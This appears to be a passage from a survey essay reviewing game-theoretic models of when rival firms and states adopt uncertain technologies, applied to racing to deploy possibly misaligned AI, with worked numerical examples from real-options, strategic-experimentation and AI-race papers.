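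For example, suppose a state with no rival has a system that costs 10 to deploy and is worth 24 if it works, with p at 0.5. Deploying now is worth 2. If another year of testing would show whether the system works, the state could wait and deploy only if it does. Waiting is then worth half of 14, or 7, which falls to about 6.65 after a year's discounting at 5 per cent. The option to delay therefore adds 4.65. Deploying at once would be better only if p were above about 0.93.

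Jensen (1982), whose model Hoppe describes, showed that a firm receiving free but unreliable signals about a technology revises its estimate after each one and adopts once the estimate passes a fixed threshold. Misleading early signals can still lead it to make a mistake. Jensen later found that a firm that can gather more information demands more confidence, and so tends to adopt later. By the same reasoning, a government that gets better at testing its systems might take longer to deploy them.

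Long delays do happen in industry. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking developed in 1949. No major American steel producer adopted it until 1964, but by 1980 the furnace accounted for 80 per cent of the country's steel capacity. This fits the theory, although the fifteen-year delay could have other causes, such as poor management.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, showed that rivals can still wait for better news even when the winner takes the whole prize. Competition for such a prize seems to destroy the option to wait, because each side has reason to move as soon as doing so is barely worthwhile.

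In the model, two firms can each start a research project aimed at the same patent. Starting costs K, which the firm can't recover, and the project then has a constant chance h per year of succeeding. The first firm to succeed gets the patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value moves up and down at random, so if a firm waits, the patent may become worth far more or far less.

Weeds first derives the patent value at which a firm with no rival should start. If the value has no general tendency to rise, her formula becomes:

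starting value = m × K(r + h)/h

Here r is the discount rate. Without m, the formula gives the value at which the project breaks even. The multiplier m accounts for the option to delay and equals β/(β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²) and σ is the volatility of the patent's value, roughly the size of its usual swings over a year. Higher volatility makes m larger and the firm wait longer.

Let K be 10 and let r and h both be 5 per cent, so that the project breaks even when the patent is worth 20. Weeds's formulas then give these starting values:

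| Volatility | Firm with no rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 50 | One starts at 29, the other at 58 |
| 50 per cent | 85 | Both can hold back until 128 |

At the lower volatility, the only equilibrium is a race in which the first firm starts far too early, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. At the higher volatility, both firms can wait longer than a firm with no rival would.

They can do so because the advantage of starting first is smaller than it seems. A project with a 5 per cent chance of success each year may well produce nothing before the other firm joins in. The other firm is also likely to join in sooner, because its rival might now win the patent. Each firm knows that starting would set off a patent race, and both prefer that race to begin when the patent is worth more. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away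 near the end.

Racing is still an equilibrium at the higher volatility, but Weeds considers waiting the more reasonable outcome because both firms prefer it. In her numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely as volatility or the discount rate rises, and less likely as h rises. She also finds that the firms can wait too long. They hold back and then start at the same time, whereas if they planned together, they would start one project earlier and the other later.

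How far this applies to rival states depends mostly on h. A government deciding whether to begin a crash programme to build advanced AI is roughly in the position of Weeds's firms. The programme might take years to succeed, and starting it would probably provoke the rival to start one too. A government deciding whether to deploy a finished system may gain its advantage almost at once, which corresponds to a very large h. Preemption then completely removes the option to delay, and the first firm starts as soon as it expects to break even. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain before the programmes begin than after both states have a system ready.

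In another of Hoppe's models, firms improve a technology through research and can also learn by watching each other. A firm with a rival may insist on a higher expected profit before adopting the finished technology than a firm without one, even where going first brings a strong advantage. This is because competition reduces the profits the firm gives up by waiting. The argument is less convincing for states, since a government that fears being dominated will probably think it has more to lose by waiting when it has a rival.

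### What the first mover can lose

In all of these models, the first mover can lose no more than its investment. Hoppe's first adopter may pay for a technology that turns out to be worthless, and Weeds's firms may spend K and lose the patent. A state that deploys a misaligned AI system could lose much more than it spent on deployment.

Suppose that in the example with payoffs of 24 and 16, a failure also reduces the deploying state's payoff by 20. L becomes 44p − 30, while F is still 6p. Neither state will now go first unless p is above about 0.68, and they race only if it is above about 0.79. At p = 0.6, where they would have raced before, neither deploys.

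That calculation assumes that the follower can safely watch the first deployer fail. Hoppe's second firm always can, because if the technology turns out to be bad, the firm can decline to buy it and carry on as before. If the first deployer's failure also damaged the follower, declining to deploy would not protect it.

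## 1994–2015: Waiting to learn from another's experiment

In Hoppe's model, everyone learns whether a technology works as soon as one firm adopts it. In other economists' models, a player may see only that its rival has acted, not the result, or may have to watch a technology for years before it can be confident. In both cases, nobody learns anything until somebody acts, and each player would prefer its rival to act first.

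### Learning from a rival's decision

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied investors who each know whether they have a promising opportunity but not how many others have one. Each opportunity is likely to be worth more when more investors have one. Investors reveal their opportunities only by investing, so each has a reason to wait and see how many others invest. Investing first brings no advantage. Ohio State University lecture notes of the same title give the example of firms in a recession that want to know whether returns have recovered. The recession continues if they all wait to find out.

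The same problem can arise between two states. Suppose a new kind of AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each state privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The payoff from deploying the system is 40 if it is safe and −60 if it isn't. A state with a good test result expects 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 from deploying at once. If it knew its rival's result was also good, it would expect about 24, and if it knew its rival's was bad, it would expect to lose 10. A state with a bad result never deploys.

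If the states shared their results, a state with a good result would deploy only when both were good, and would expect 14.2 on average instead of 10. Without sharing, it can only watch whether its rival deploys. Let d be the probability that a rival with a good result deploys in the first year. A state that waits, and deploys a year later only if its rival has done so, expects 14.2 × d, less 5 per cent for the delay. In equilibrium this equals the value of deploying at once:

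0.95 × 14.2 × d = 10, so d ≈ 0.74

A state that waits and sees its rival not deploy becomes slightly too pessimistic to deploy, so it gives up. Even when both results are good, there is therefore about a 7 per cent chance that both states wait, take each other's inaction as a bad sign, and never deploy.

On average, each state with a good result still gets only 10, no more than if it couldn't see its rival at all. The lecture notes show that this holds generally whenever some players delay, because they lose as much by delaying as they gain by watching. *Rational Herds* (2003), a book on social learning, describes such equilibria as a balance between the loss from delay and the value of avoiding an investment that a player would want to undo after bad news.

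Reaction speed also matters. If states could respond to each other within days, d would fall to about 0.70 and the chance that both give up would rise to about 9 per cent. If it took seven years to see and answer a rival's deployment, a state with a good result would lose too much by waiting and would deploy at once. This matches Chamley and Gale's finding that investment can collapse when players can react very quickly, but not when they react slowly. Quick reactions encourage waiting here because a state loses little by watching its rival, whereas in Fudenberg and Tirole's model they helped two firms wait because neither could gain a lead.

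Adding more players doesn't solve the problem. Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain number, extra players delay, and the flow of information stays the same. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. When there are very many patient players, hardly anyone makes a bad investment, but they may all pass up a good one. Two states don't have this protection, because even if both their tests go well, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that the system is unsafe.

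A government would also learn less from its rival's deployment than these investors learn from each other. An investor in the model acts only if it has a good opportunity, but a rival state might deploy either because its tests went well or because it was afraid of coming second. If it deployed out of fear, its deployment is weak evidence of safety, and a government that treated it as good news could make the same mistake.

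### When the news is a success

A state learns more if it can see the results of its rival's deployment as well as the decision to deploy. Economists use the term "strategic experimentation" for situations in which several players try the same uncertain technology and watch each other's results. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) solves a version in which news comes in the form of successes. Each player divides its effort between an established technology with a known return and a new one that is either good or bad. A good one produces successes at random times, and a bad one never does. One success by anyone proves that the technology is good, and everyone then adopts it. Until a success occurs, the players grow more pessimistic. One example in the paper is health authorities testing a new drug on some of their patients.

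Let s be the yearly return from the established technology and g the return from a good new one. Let μ be the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good technology produces successes. If n players act together in their joint interest, they should abandon the new technology when the chance that it is good falls to:

μs / [(μ + n)(g − s) + μs]

Suppose s is 1, g is 2, the discount rate is 5 per cent and a good technology produces a success once every five years on average, so that μ is 0.25. A state acting alone would stop when the chance fell to about 0.17. Two states acting together would continue until it fell to 0.10, because each success would benefit both.

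When two states act separately, they stop trials once the chance that the technology is good falls to 0.17, as a single state would. Keller and colleagues show that this holds in the only equilibrium where all players behave alike, however many there are. If the states start from an even chance, they carry out about eight years of full-scale trials between them, compared with eleven if they act together. As a result, they abandon a good technology 20 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent. They are also slower, because both run full-scale trials only while the chance that the technology is good is above about 0.41. Below that, each cuts back and relies partly on the other.

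This is free-riding, because a state that runs a trial bears the whole burden while its rival gets half of the benefit of the information. The state also can't expect its own success to lead its rival to discover anything more that would help it, since one success already settles the question.

The states can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues found that the more evenly the players share the burden of the late trials, the faster they learn. If they alternate in smaller and smaller rounds, so that nobody is ever the last to contribute, they can do almost as many trials as they would if they cooperated, though still too slowly. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) found that when two players differ in how well they can explore the new technology, every equilibrium of this type has the same total amount of experimentation, but at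 different speeds.

These results all assume that a player's plan depends only on the current odds, not on how its rival has behaved. Keller and colleagues point to models of other public goods in which players contribute efficiently because anyone who stops loses everyone else's future contributions. Two governments could conceivably make such a bargain over safety trials, but each would need to check that the other was keeping to it.

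### When the news is a failure

Misalignment is more likely to be revealed by an accident than by a success. In *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady 2015), a good technology never fails and a bad one fails at random times, so a single failure proves that a technology is bad, and the longer it runs without failing, the more likely it is to be good. *Breakdowns* mentions Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

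Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a system is safe, and an unsafe system would fail visibly at a rate of 0.5 a year. An unsafe system would then have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through a year without failing. Out of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and about 12 of the 20 unsafe ones have not failed after a year. The chance that a system with a clean record is safe is therefore 80/92, or about 0.87. After three years it is about 0.95. In general, if p is the initial chance that the system is safe and f is the failure rate of an unsafe one, the chance after t years without a failure is:

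p / [p + (1 − p)e^(−ft)]

If both states deploy similar systems, evidence builds up twice as fast, and they reach 0.95 in a year and a half. Keller and Rady also consider good technologies that occasionally fail, so a failure is not conclusive. If a safe system failed at a rate of 0.1 a year, one failure at the start would reduce the chance of safety from 0.8 to about 0.44.

Each player again chooses how widely to use the new technology. Suppose a safe system is worth s a year more than the existing technology, and each failure costs C to the state that suffers it. If n states deploy fully and withdraw for good after the first failure, each one's expected cost, expressed as a yearly amount, is:

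(1 − p) × nf/(r + nf) × (rC/n + s)

The middle term discounts the failure because it comes later. The last term is each state's share of the damage, spread over time, plus the benefit it loses by going back to the old technology. Deploying is worthwhile if this total is less than s, which is what a state gives up by never deploying.

Let s be 1, C be 100, r be 5 per cent and f be 0.5. Keller and Rady's formulas then give these minimum chances of safety:

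| Situation | Minimum chance of safety for any deployment |
|---|---|
| One state alone | 0.82 |
| Two states acting separately | 0.79 |
| Two states acting together | 0.70 |

Having a rival makes a state slightly more willing to try the system. This did not happen when the news came from successes rather than failures. A year without failures makes the rival more confident, so it deploys more widely and produces evidence that the first state can use. Keller and Rady call this an encouragement effect and find it in every equilibrium they study.

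The states may still learn very slowly. If they start with a 0.8 chance of safety, two states acting together would deploy fully, and within two years they would either have seen a failure or raised their estimate to about 0.96. Acting separately, each would start by deploying at about half of one per cent of full scale, because each would rather the other ran the risk. Without a failure, they would take about 27 years to reach 0.96. The delay is this long only because 0.8 is so close to the minimum. Starting from 0.9, they would take about three years separately and one year together. Once they reach 0.96, they stop free-riding and both deploy fully.

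In other equilibria, one state deploys while the other watches. With two players, the one that holds back while the risk is highest can end up worse off than the one that goes first. The player that waits starts deploying only if its rival has had no failures, and the rival may then stop and watch in turn. Keller and Rady also find that players in the symmetric equilibrium would sometimes refuse free information that moved their estimate only slightly, because the change in the other players' behaviour would hurt them more than the information helped. A minor public test result might therefore leave two cautious governments worse off on average, though a conclusive one would help both.

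### What a clean record cannot show

A clean record is reassuring only if people would have seen a failure. If a rival state concealed or missed four out of five failures, a system that failed 0.5 times a year would appear to fail 0.1 times a year. The table shows how the chance that the system is safe changes from an initial 0.8 as years pass without a visible failure.

| Years without a visible failure | Unsafe system visibly fails 0.5 times a year | 0.1 times a year | 0.01 times a year |
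|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

So after three years, a government that assumed it would see every failure would be 95 per cent confident when it should be only 84 per cent. Keller and Rady's players never make this mistake, because they see every outcome and know both failure rates. A government watching a hostile state's military AI would not see every outcome or know either rate.

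Failures may also take time to appear. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model research whose outcomes emerge only after a lag, a problem they say economists have largely overlooked. If harm took two years to show, three years of clean operation would provide only one year of evidence, and the chance of safety would be 0.87 instead of 0.95.

The assumption of a steady failure rate is harder to defend for misaligned AI. A system might behave well during a limited deployment and cause harm only when it controlled something important. Safe and unsafe systems would then have the same early record, so that record wouldn't help tell them apart. A real system could also have any of a wide range of failure rates, but Horner and Skrzypacz note in a survey that economists have solved these games only for a limited class of cases with two possibilities.

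A rare but fatal failure is the most serious problem. The last column of the table describes a system that would cause a disaster about once a century. A government would learn almost nothing about it from ten quiet years, and there might be no smaller accidents first. A state tries an uncertain system partly because it can withdraw if things go wrong, and a terminal failure removes that option. In the example above, a lone state needs to be 82 per cent confident if it can withdraw, but 98 per cent confident if it can't. Models in which players learn from failures therefore make irreversible early deployment look safer than it is.

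### When delay is wasteful and when it protects

Whether it is bad for states to wait for each other depends on what happens in the meantime. If they can learn only from deployment and nothing else is improving, the delay is wasteful. After ten years, they know no more than they did at the start and have gone without the benefits of a system that was probably safe. These conditions hold in all three models, which is why free-riding counts as a loss in them.

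If safety improves during the wait, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, delay may reduce the danger. A state benefits from this even if it delays only because it hopes its rival will go first.

Delay can also protect people outside the game. Keller and Rady's joint optimum counts only the players' losses. Suppose each failure in the example also does 100 in harm to bystanders, who get none of the benefits. Then nobody should deploy until the chance of safety is at least 0.83. Two states acting separately would start too early, at 0.79, but free-riding would limit the damage by keeping their deployments small.

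None of these models includes an advantage from being ahead of a rival, which can easily outweigh the temptation to free-ride. Suppose a state that deploys first gains an extra 1 a year at its rival's expense until the rival also deploys, which is no more than the system's ordinary benefit. If the state expected its rival to hold back, it would deploy at a 0.69 chance of safety instead of waiting for 0.82. The best threshold for the two states together is 0.70, so the state would go from being too cautious to deploying slightly too early.

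## 2013–2024: Races in which one side's failure harms both

In the models of experimentation, a failure hurts only the player that causes it, and nobody gains by being ahead. Starting in 2013, researchers concerned with AI safety built models in which whoever succeeds first wins a prize and a disaster harms every player.

### One choice between safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses once how much care to take, from none (0) to complete (1). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 for building a safe AI and 1 − e if a rival builds one, where e is again the enmity between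 them. If the winner's AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0.

Surprisingly, they find that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3. If neither team knows either team's skill, both take complete care and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own skill, their formulas give a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and if each knows both teams' skills, the chance is 30 per cent.

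When each team knows both teams' skill, the danger comes from close races, because the stronger team has to take less care to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own skill, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. The first case is usually more dangerous, but the second can be when enmity is low and skill matters little. Knowing neither team's skill is never more dangerous than either case.

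Teams in this model can't choose when to deploy. The winning team can't hold back a finished system until it is safer, though that option matters most for two states deciding whether to wait.

### Deploying now or learning more first

Stafford and colleagues give states that choice. Their posted draft, dated November 2022, is marked preliminary.

A state's level of knowledge determines what it can build. At level 1, it can deploy only a basic version of the technology. At level 2, it can deploy a more powerful version, or one that is as powerful as the basic version but safer because the state understands the technology better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology, and deployment is safe and always works. A state can also deploy nothing and hope to reach the next level. Below level 3, deploying the most powerful version a state can build is called full deployment and carries the highest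 risk of disaster.

A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the race continues. If both states deploy at once, the more powerful version takes effect first. A state that waits learns only from its own research, because a disaster ends the game and a rival's harmless failure doesn't change what the waiting state knows.

A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, so e, or enmity, measures how much risk of disaster the state would accept to avoid losing. If e is 0.3, a state facing certain defeat would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of disaster in exchange for winning the rest of the time. Enmity can be high because two governments are old enemies, or because the technology is so powerful that coming second is dangerous. Stafford and colleagues keep e below 1, which excludes any government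 that would rather share a disaster than see its rival win.

Stafford and colleagues compute one case in which e is 0.3 and each state has a 25 per cent chance per period of reaching the next level. The front-runner starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The front-runner's most powerful version ends the race 95 per cent of the time, through either victory or disaster. Its weaker version ends the race half the time and has a 5 per cent risk of disaster.

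The game can have several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest overall chance of disaster. As the disaster risk of a full deployment rises, this safest equilibrium changes at about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. Solving their model at three levels of risk gives these results:

| Disaster risk of one full deployment | Front-runner | Laggard | If the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
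|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 per cent | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Both deploy fully | 17 per cent |
| 18 per cent | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Both deploy fully | 9 per cent |
| 22 per cent | Waits | Waits | Both deploy the weaker version | 4 per cent |

### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

If research cuts the risk from a full deployment from 22 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 4 to 17 per cent. Both states' expected payoffs also fall, the front-runner's from about −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41.

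Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when each risk gets smaller. Suppose both states have reached level 2 and plan to deploy the weaker version. Each expects a payoff of about −0.22. If one switches to the more powerful version, it will almost certainly end the race immediately, so its main worry is causing a disaster. If the disaster risk is 22 per cent, it expects about −0.23 from switching, so it doesn't switch. If the risk is 16 per cent, it expects −0.17, so it does. Its rival reasons the same way, and when both switch, each expects −0.29.

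The prospect of that tie also affects what the front-runner does earlier. At 22 per cent, it can wait for level 3, because even if the laggard catches up, both will use the weaker version. At 18 per cent, both would deploy fully if the laggard caught up, so the front-runner tries to win first with its weaker version. At 16 per cent, the laggard also finds full deployment worth the risk, and the front-runner responds by deploying fully too.

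Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, but they may not bring it back down to what it was when a full deployment was so dangerous that nobody tried it. Even if the risk of a full deployment fell to 5 per cent, the same as for the weaker version, the race would end in disaster about 5 per cent of the time, which is still slightly more often than when nobody tried it.

Greater enmity makes this reversal less likely, but only because the states are already reckless. If enmity (e) is 0.6, both states deploy fully whenever the risk of doing so is below about 30 per cent. Cutting that risk from 22 to 16 per cent then reduces the overall chance of disaster from about 24 to 17 per cent. Small safety improvements are therefore most likely to backfire between rivals that are only moderately hostile and have so far held back.

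Stafford and colleagues write that major powers have avoided fielding fully autonomous weapons, for example, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial safety improvements, they write, might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety work until it greatly reduces the risk, or could focus on making less powerful versions safer.

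That advice depends on states reaching the safest equilibrium, and they may not. At a risk of 22 per cent, if each of two tied states expected the other to deploy fully, both would do so. The overall chance of disaster would then be about 10 per cent instead of 4, and the states would have less restraint to abandon if safety improved. A model with three levels of knowledge is a weak basis for a step as drastic as withholding safety research from a rival. The argument is more useful as a warning that a government should ask how its rival will respond to safer technology.

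### When the laggard is the more dangerous player

Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear front-runner can be more dangerous than a close one when enmity is high and the laggard's basic version has a reasonable chance of winning.

In one example from the range studied, states learn slowly, with a 1 per cent chance per period of reaching the next level. If the laggard deploys, it has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 per cent chance of winning. The front-runner can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of winning.

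With e at 0.9, a laggard that waits has an expected payoff of about −0.88, because it will probably lose. A disaster would leave it only 0.12 worse off than that, while a win would leave it 0.88 better off. Weighted by probability, the possible win adds about 0.026 to the laggard's expected payoff from deploying and the possible disaster subtracts about 0.013, so it deploys even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. With e at 0.3, the expected payoff from waiting is about −0.34. The laggard waits because a disaster would be much worse than the defeat it expects.

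The lagging state starts deploying when e reaches about 0.8. When e is 0.9, the race ends in disaster 41 per cent of the time if one state is behind, but 7 per cent of the time if both are at level 2, because a state that has caught up can compete using the safer version. When e is 0.3, the chance of disaster is about 7 per cent in either case.

A laggard with almost no chance of winning is less dangerous. If its version won only 1 per cent of the time, it would wait even with e at 0.9. A laggard that begins to catch up may therefore become more dangerous for a time, because it is strong enough to gamble but still too weak to compete safely. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or the front-runner pull further ahead, but they think reducing enmity may work better.

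Some experimental evidence supports this account of laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. A government would have far more to lose than these participants. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard gambles only if defeat looks bad enough, and that threshold depends on its chances of winning and of causing a disaster.

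A desperate laggard can also make the front-runner less cautious. A victory ends the race, so the front-runner can prevent its rival from causing a disaster by winning first. Shared harm thus gives it an extra reason to deploy, although later authors disagree about whether shared harm deters deployment overall. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it. In that version, the extra reason to deploy disappears, but the fear of losing is enough that safer technology can still backfire and a capable laggard can still be the greater danger. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, likewise confines the risk to developers who skip safety work.

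### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep their choice between care and speed but allow for luck, and their players are states. If one state's score is higher than the other's by g, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−mg))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. When m is 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance when m is 2 and 73 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

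Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. Taking less care gives a state a better chance of winning but makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. These effects balance when each state's level of care is 2/(em), capped at 1 (complete care). If e is 0.9 and m is 2, neither state takes any risk. If m rises to 5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent, and at 10 it is 78 per cent. If the higher score always won, two equal states would take no care.

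The effect of information therefore depends on m. With e at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than only their own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Knowing each other's capabilities keeps a weak state from gambling in the mistaken belief that it is far behind. But states that learn they are almost level cut corners if a tiny lead is likely to decide the race.

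A race probably becomes more decisive as researchers learn what they have to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could accurately forecast how long its bombs would take to build, and its spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is more useful early in a race, while secrecy may be safer near the end.

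Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War history. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that they were narrowly behind in space, and they sped up. These few cases fit the theory but can't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

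In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. The case for secrecy late in a race is particularly uncertain, because the states in their model choose their level of care only once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that when rivals can respond, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

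In the main version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too, and find that the overall risk is higher. Each state's safety then depends partly on its rival's care, so each benefits less from being careful and takes less care. Two states that both test powerful AI systems are likely to be in this position.

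### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

In a July 2022 draft, also preliminary, Stafford and Trager ask whether the leading state could persuade the other to stop racing. In their model, a failure harms both states but doesn't end the game. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery, a harmful failure or both. At some unknown point, a further discovery produces a transformative AI, which permanently benefits the state that makes it and harms the other.

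Under the pact they propose, the laggard stops its research. Each time the front-runner makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the front-runner's mistakes, and fewer failures occur because only one state is experimenting. The pact thus provides the information spillover that the model of Stafford and colleagues lacks. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

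The pact may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the front-runner has too little to fear and won't share.

In that example, losing the race to transformative AI lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction were only 1, the pact would fail whatever the size of the gap. The laggard would be willing to give up, but the front-runner would no longer fear defeat enough to share its discoveries. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, even though they usually make races more dangerous. When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a large enough gap prevents a race even without a pact, because the laggard sees no point in competing.

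Paying the laggard to stop is simpler than sharing knowledge with it, but can fail where sharing works. While the laggard isn't researching, the front-runner eventually pulls so far ahead that it no longer needs to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and races while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race remains credible. In other cases, only payment works.

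The pact can survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager find that a laggard able to research in secret may still choose not to, particularly if transformative AI is far off or a failure would be very harmful. A failure would also reveal the secret research. They expect real agreements would often need a way to detect large violations, a problem that rivals trying to agree to stop also face.

Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees may have contributed as much to the treaty's success as shared technology. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. They also cite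 a historian who denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for a promise not to acquire weapons.

The pact has a further weakness for states worried about misalignment. Stafford and Trager treat transformative AI as a pure gain for the state that builds it, with no special risk of disaster. Their pact reduces the number of dangerous experiments along the way and may give the front-runner time to be more careful. But the laggard would give up its own programme to let its rival deploy the most dangerous system first, and it would still suffer if that system were misaligned.

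## 2025 to May 2026: Whether a shared catastrophe deters the first deployer

In Stafford and Trager's pact, two states accept limits partly because a failed experiment would harm them both. Recent papers disagree about whether the prospect of shared harm also restrains states without a pact. Abraham and colleagues at RAND find that two countries can hold back once the shared harm is large enough. Tan finds that the size of the harm has no effect on when a state deploys. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the rival will do.

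### When haste costs more than it gains

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country does harm c to both when AGI arrives, through misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

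Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| If the rival | Accelerating | Keeping to the baseline | Gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps to the baseline | 84 − c | 60 | 24 − c |
| accelerates | 60 − c | 36 − c | 24 |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so speed is worth 24. Restraint by both countries is an equilibrium when the cost is larger than that:

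c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to go slowly does better by going slowly too.

The bottom row of the table is less encouraging. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever the first country does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating is then worth 24 more than keeping to the baseline, so a race remains an equilibrium however large c is.

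A higher cost, c, does reduce how much the countries need to trust each other. A country that believes its rival will keep to the baseline with probability b does better to hold back when b is greater than 24/c. This threshold is 80 per cent if c is 30, but only 24 per cent if c is 100.

In this model, the slow programme also ends in AGI, but without the extra danger, and each country has an even chance of winning. Restraint is therefore more attractive than it would be if the only safe course were never to deploy. Whether a slower programme would really avoid most of the danger is a technical question outside the model.

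### A race over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly. In each round, there is a fixed chance a that AGI arrives and the race ends. Until then, each country earns a return from ordinary AI progress, which may depend on the country's pace.

If each country must fix its pace at the outset, these interim returns can help or hinder restraint. With c at 10 and a at 10 per cent, restraint is an equilibrium only if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round by staying slow than by accelerating alone. If accelerating alone earned 2 more per round, c would have to exceed 42 for restraint to be an equilibrium. A fast programme might earn less because it diverts money from useful products, or more because it brings those products to market sooner.

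Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called a grim trigger, under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates and then both accelerate for good. If interim returns are the same at either pace, their condition simplifies to:

c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B)

When a is 10 per cent, restraint now requires c to exceed only 2.4, compared with 24 when the countries choose once. A country that abandons restraint gains an advantage for only one round, in which AGI will probably not arrive. After that, it faces an even race that will end in the shared cost.

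This protection weakens as AGI gets closer. With c at 10, the grim trigger fails once the chance of AGI arriving in the next round passes about 42 per cent. If both countries could foresee when that would happen, restraint would fail in that round and therefore in every earlier one, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The model avoids this by keeping the chance constant, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

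The countries also have to notice a violation quickly. If a country could accelerate in secret for k rounds, it would have k chances to win before its rival responded, and a in the condition would become 1 − (1 − a)^k. With c at 10 and a at 10 per cent, restraint holds only if a country can accelerate in secret for no more than five rounds. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation between the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the risks and ways to verify each side's commitments.

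A second RAND paper, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated rounds. It models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best choice in a single round is sabotage. Competition gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, destabilising new weapons or the option of a first strike. Only the last version of the model, in which existential and systemic risks accumulate, may create conditions for cooperation. Sabotage might explain why the two papers differ on repetition, since a state that has crippled its rival's programme has less retaliation to fear. In both papers, however, a large enough shared danger could restrain the two countries.

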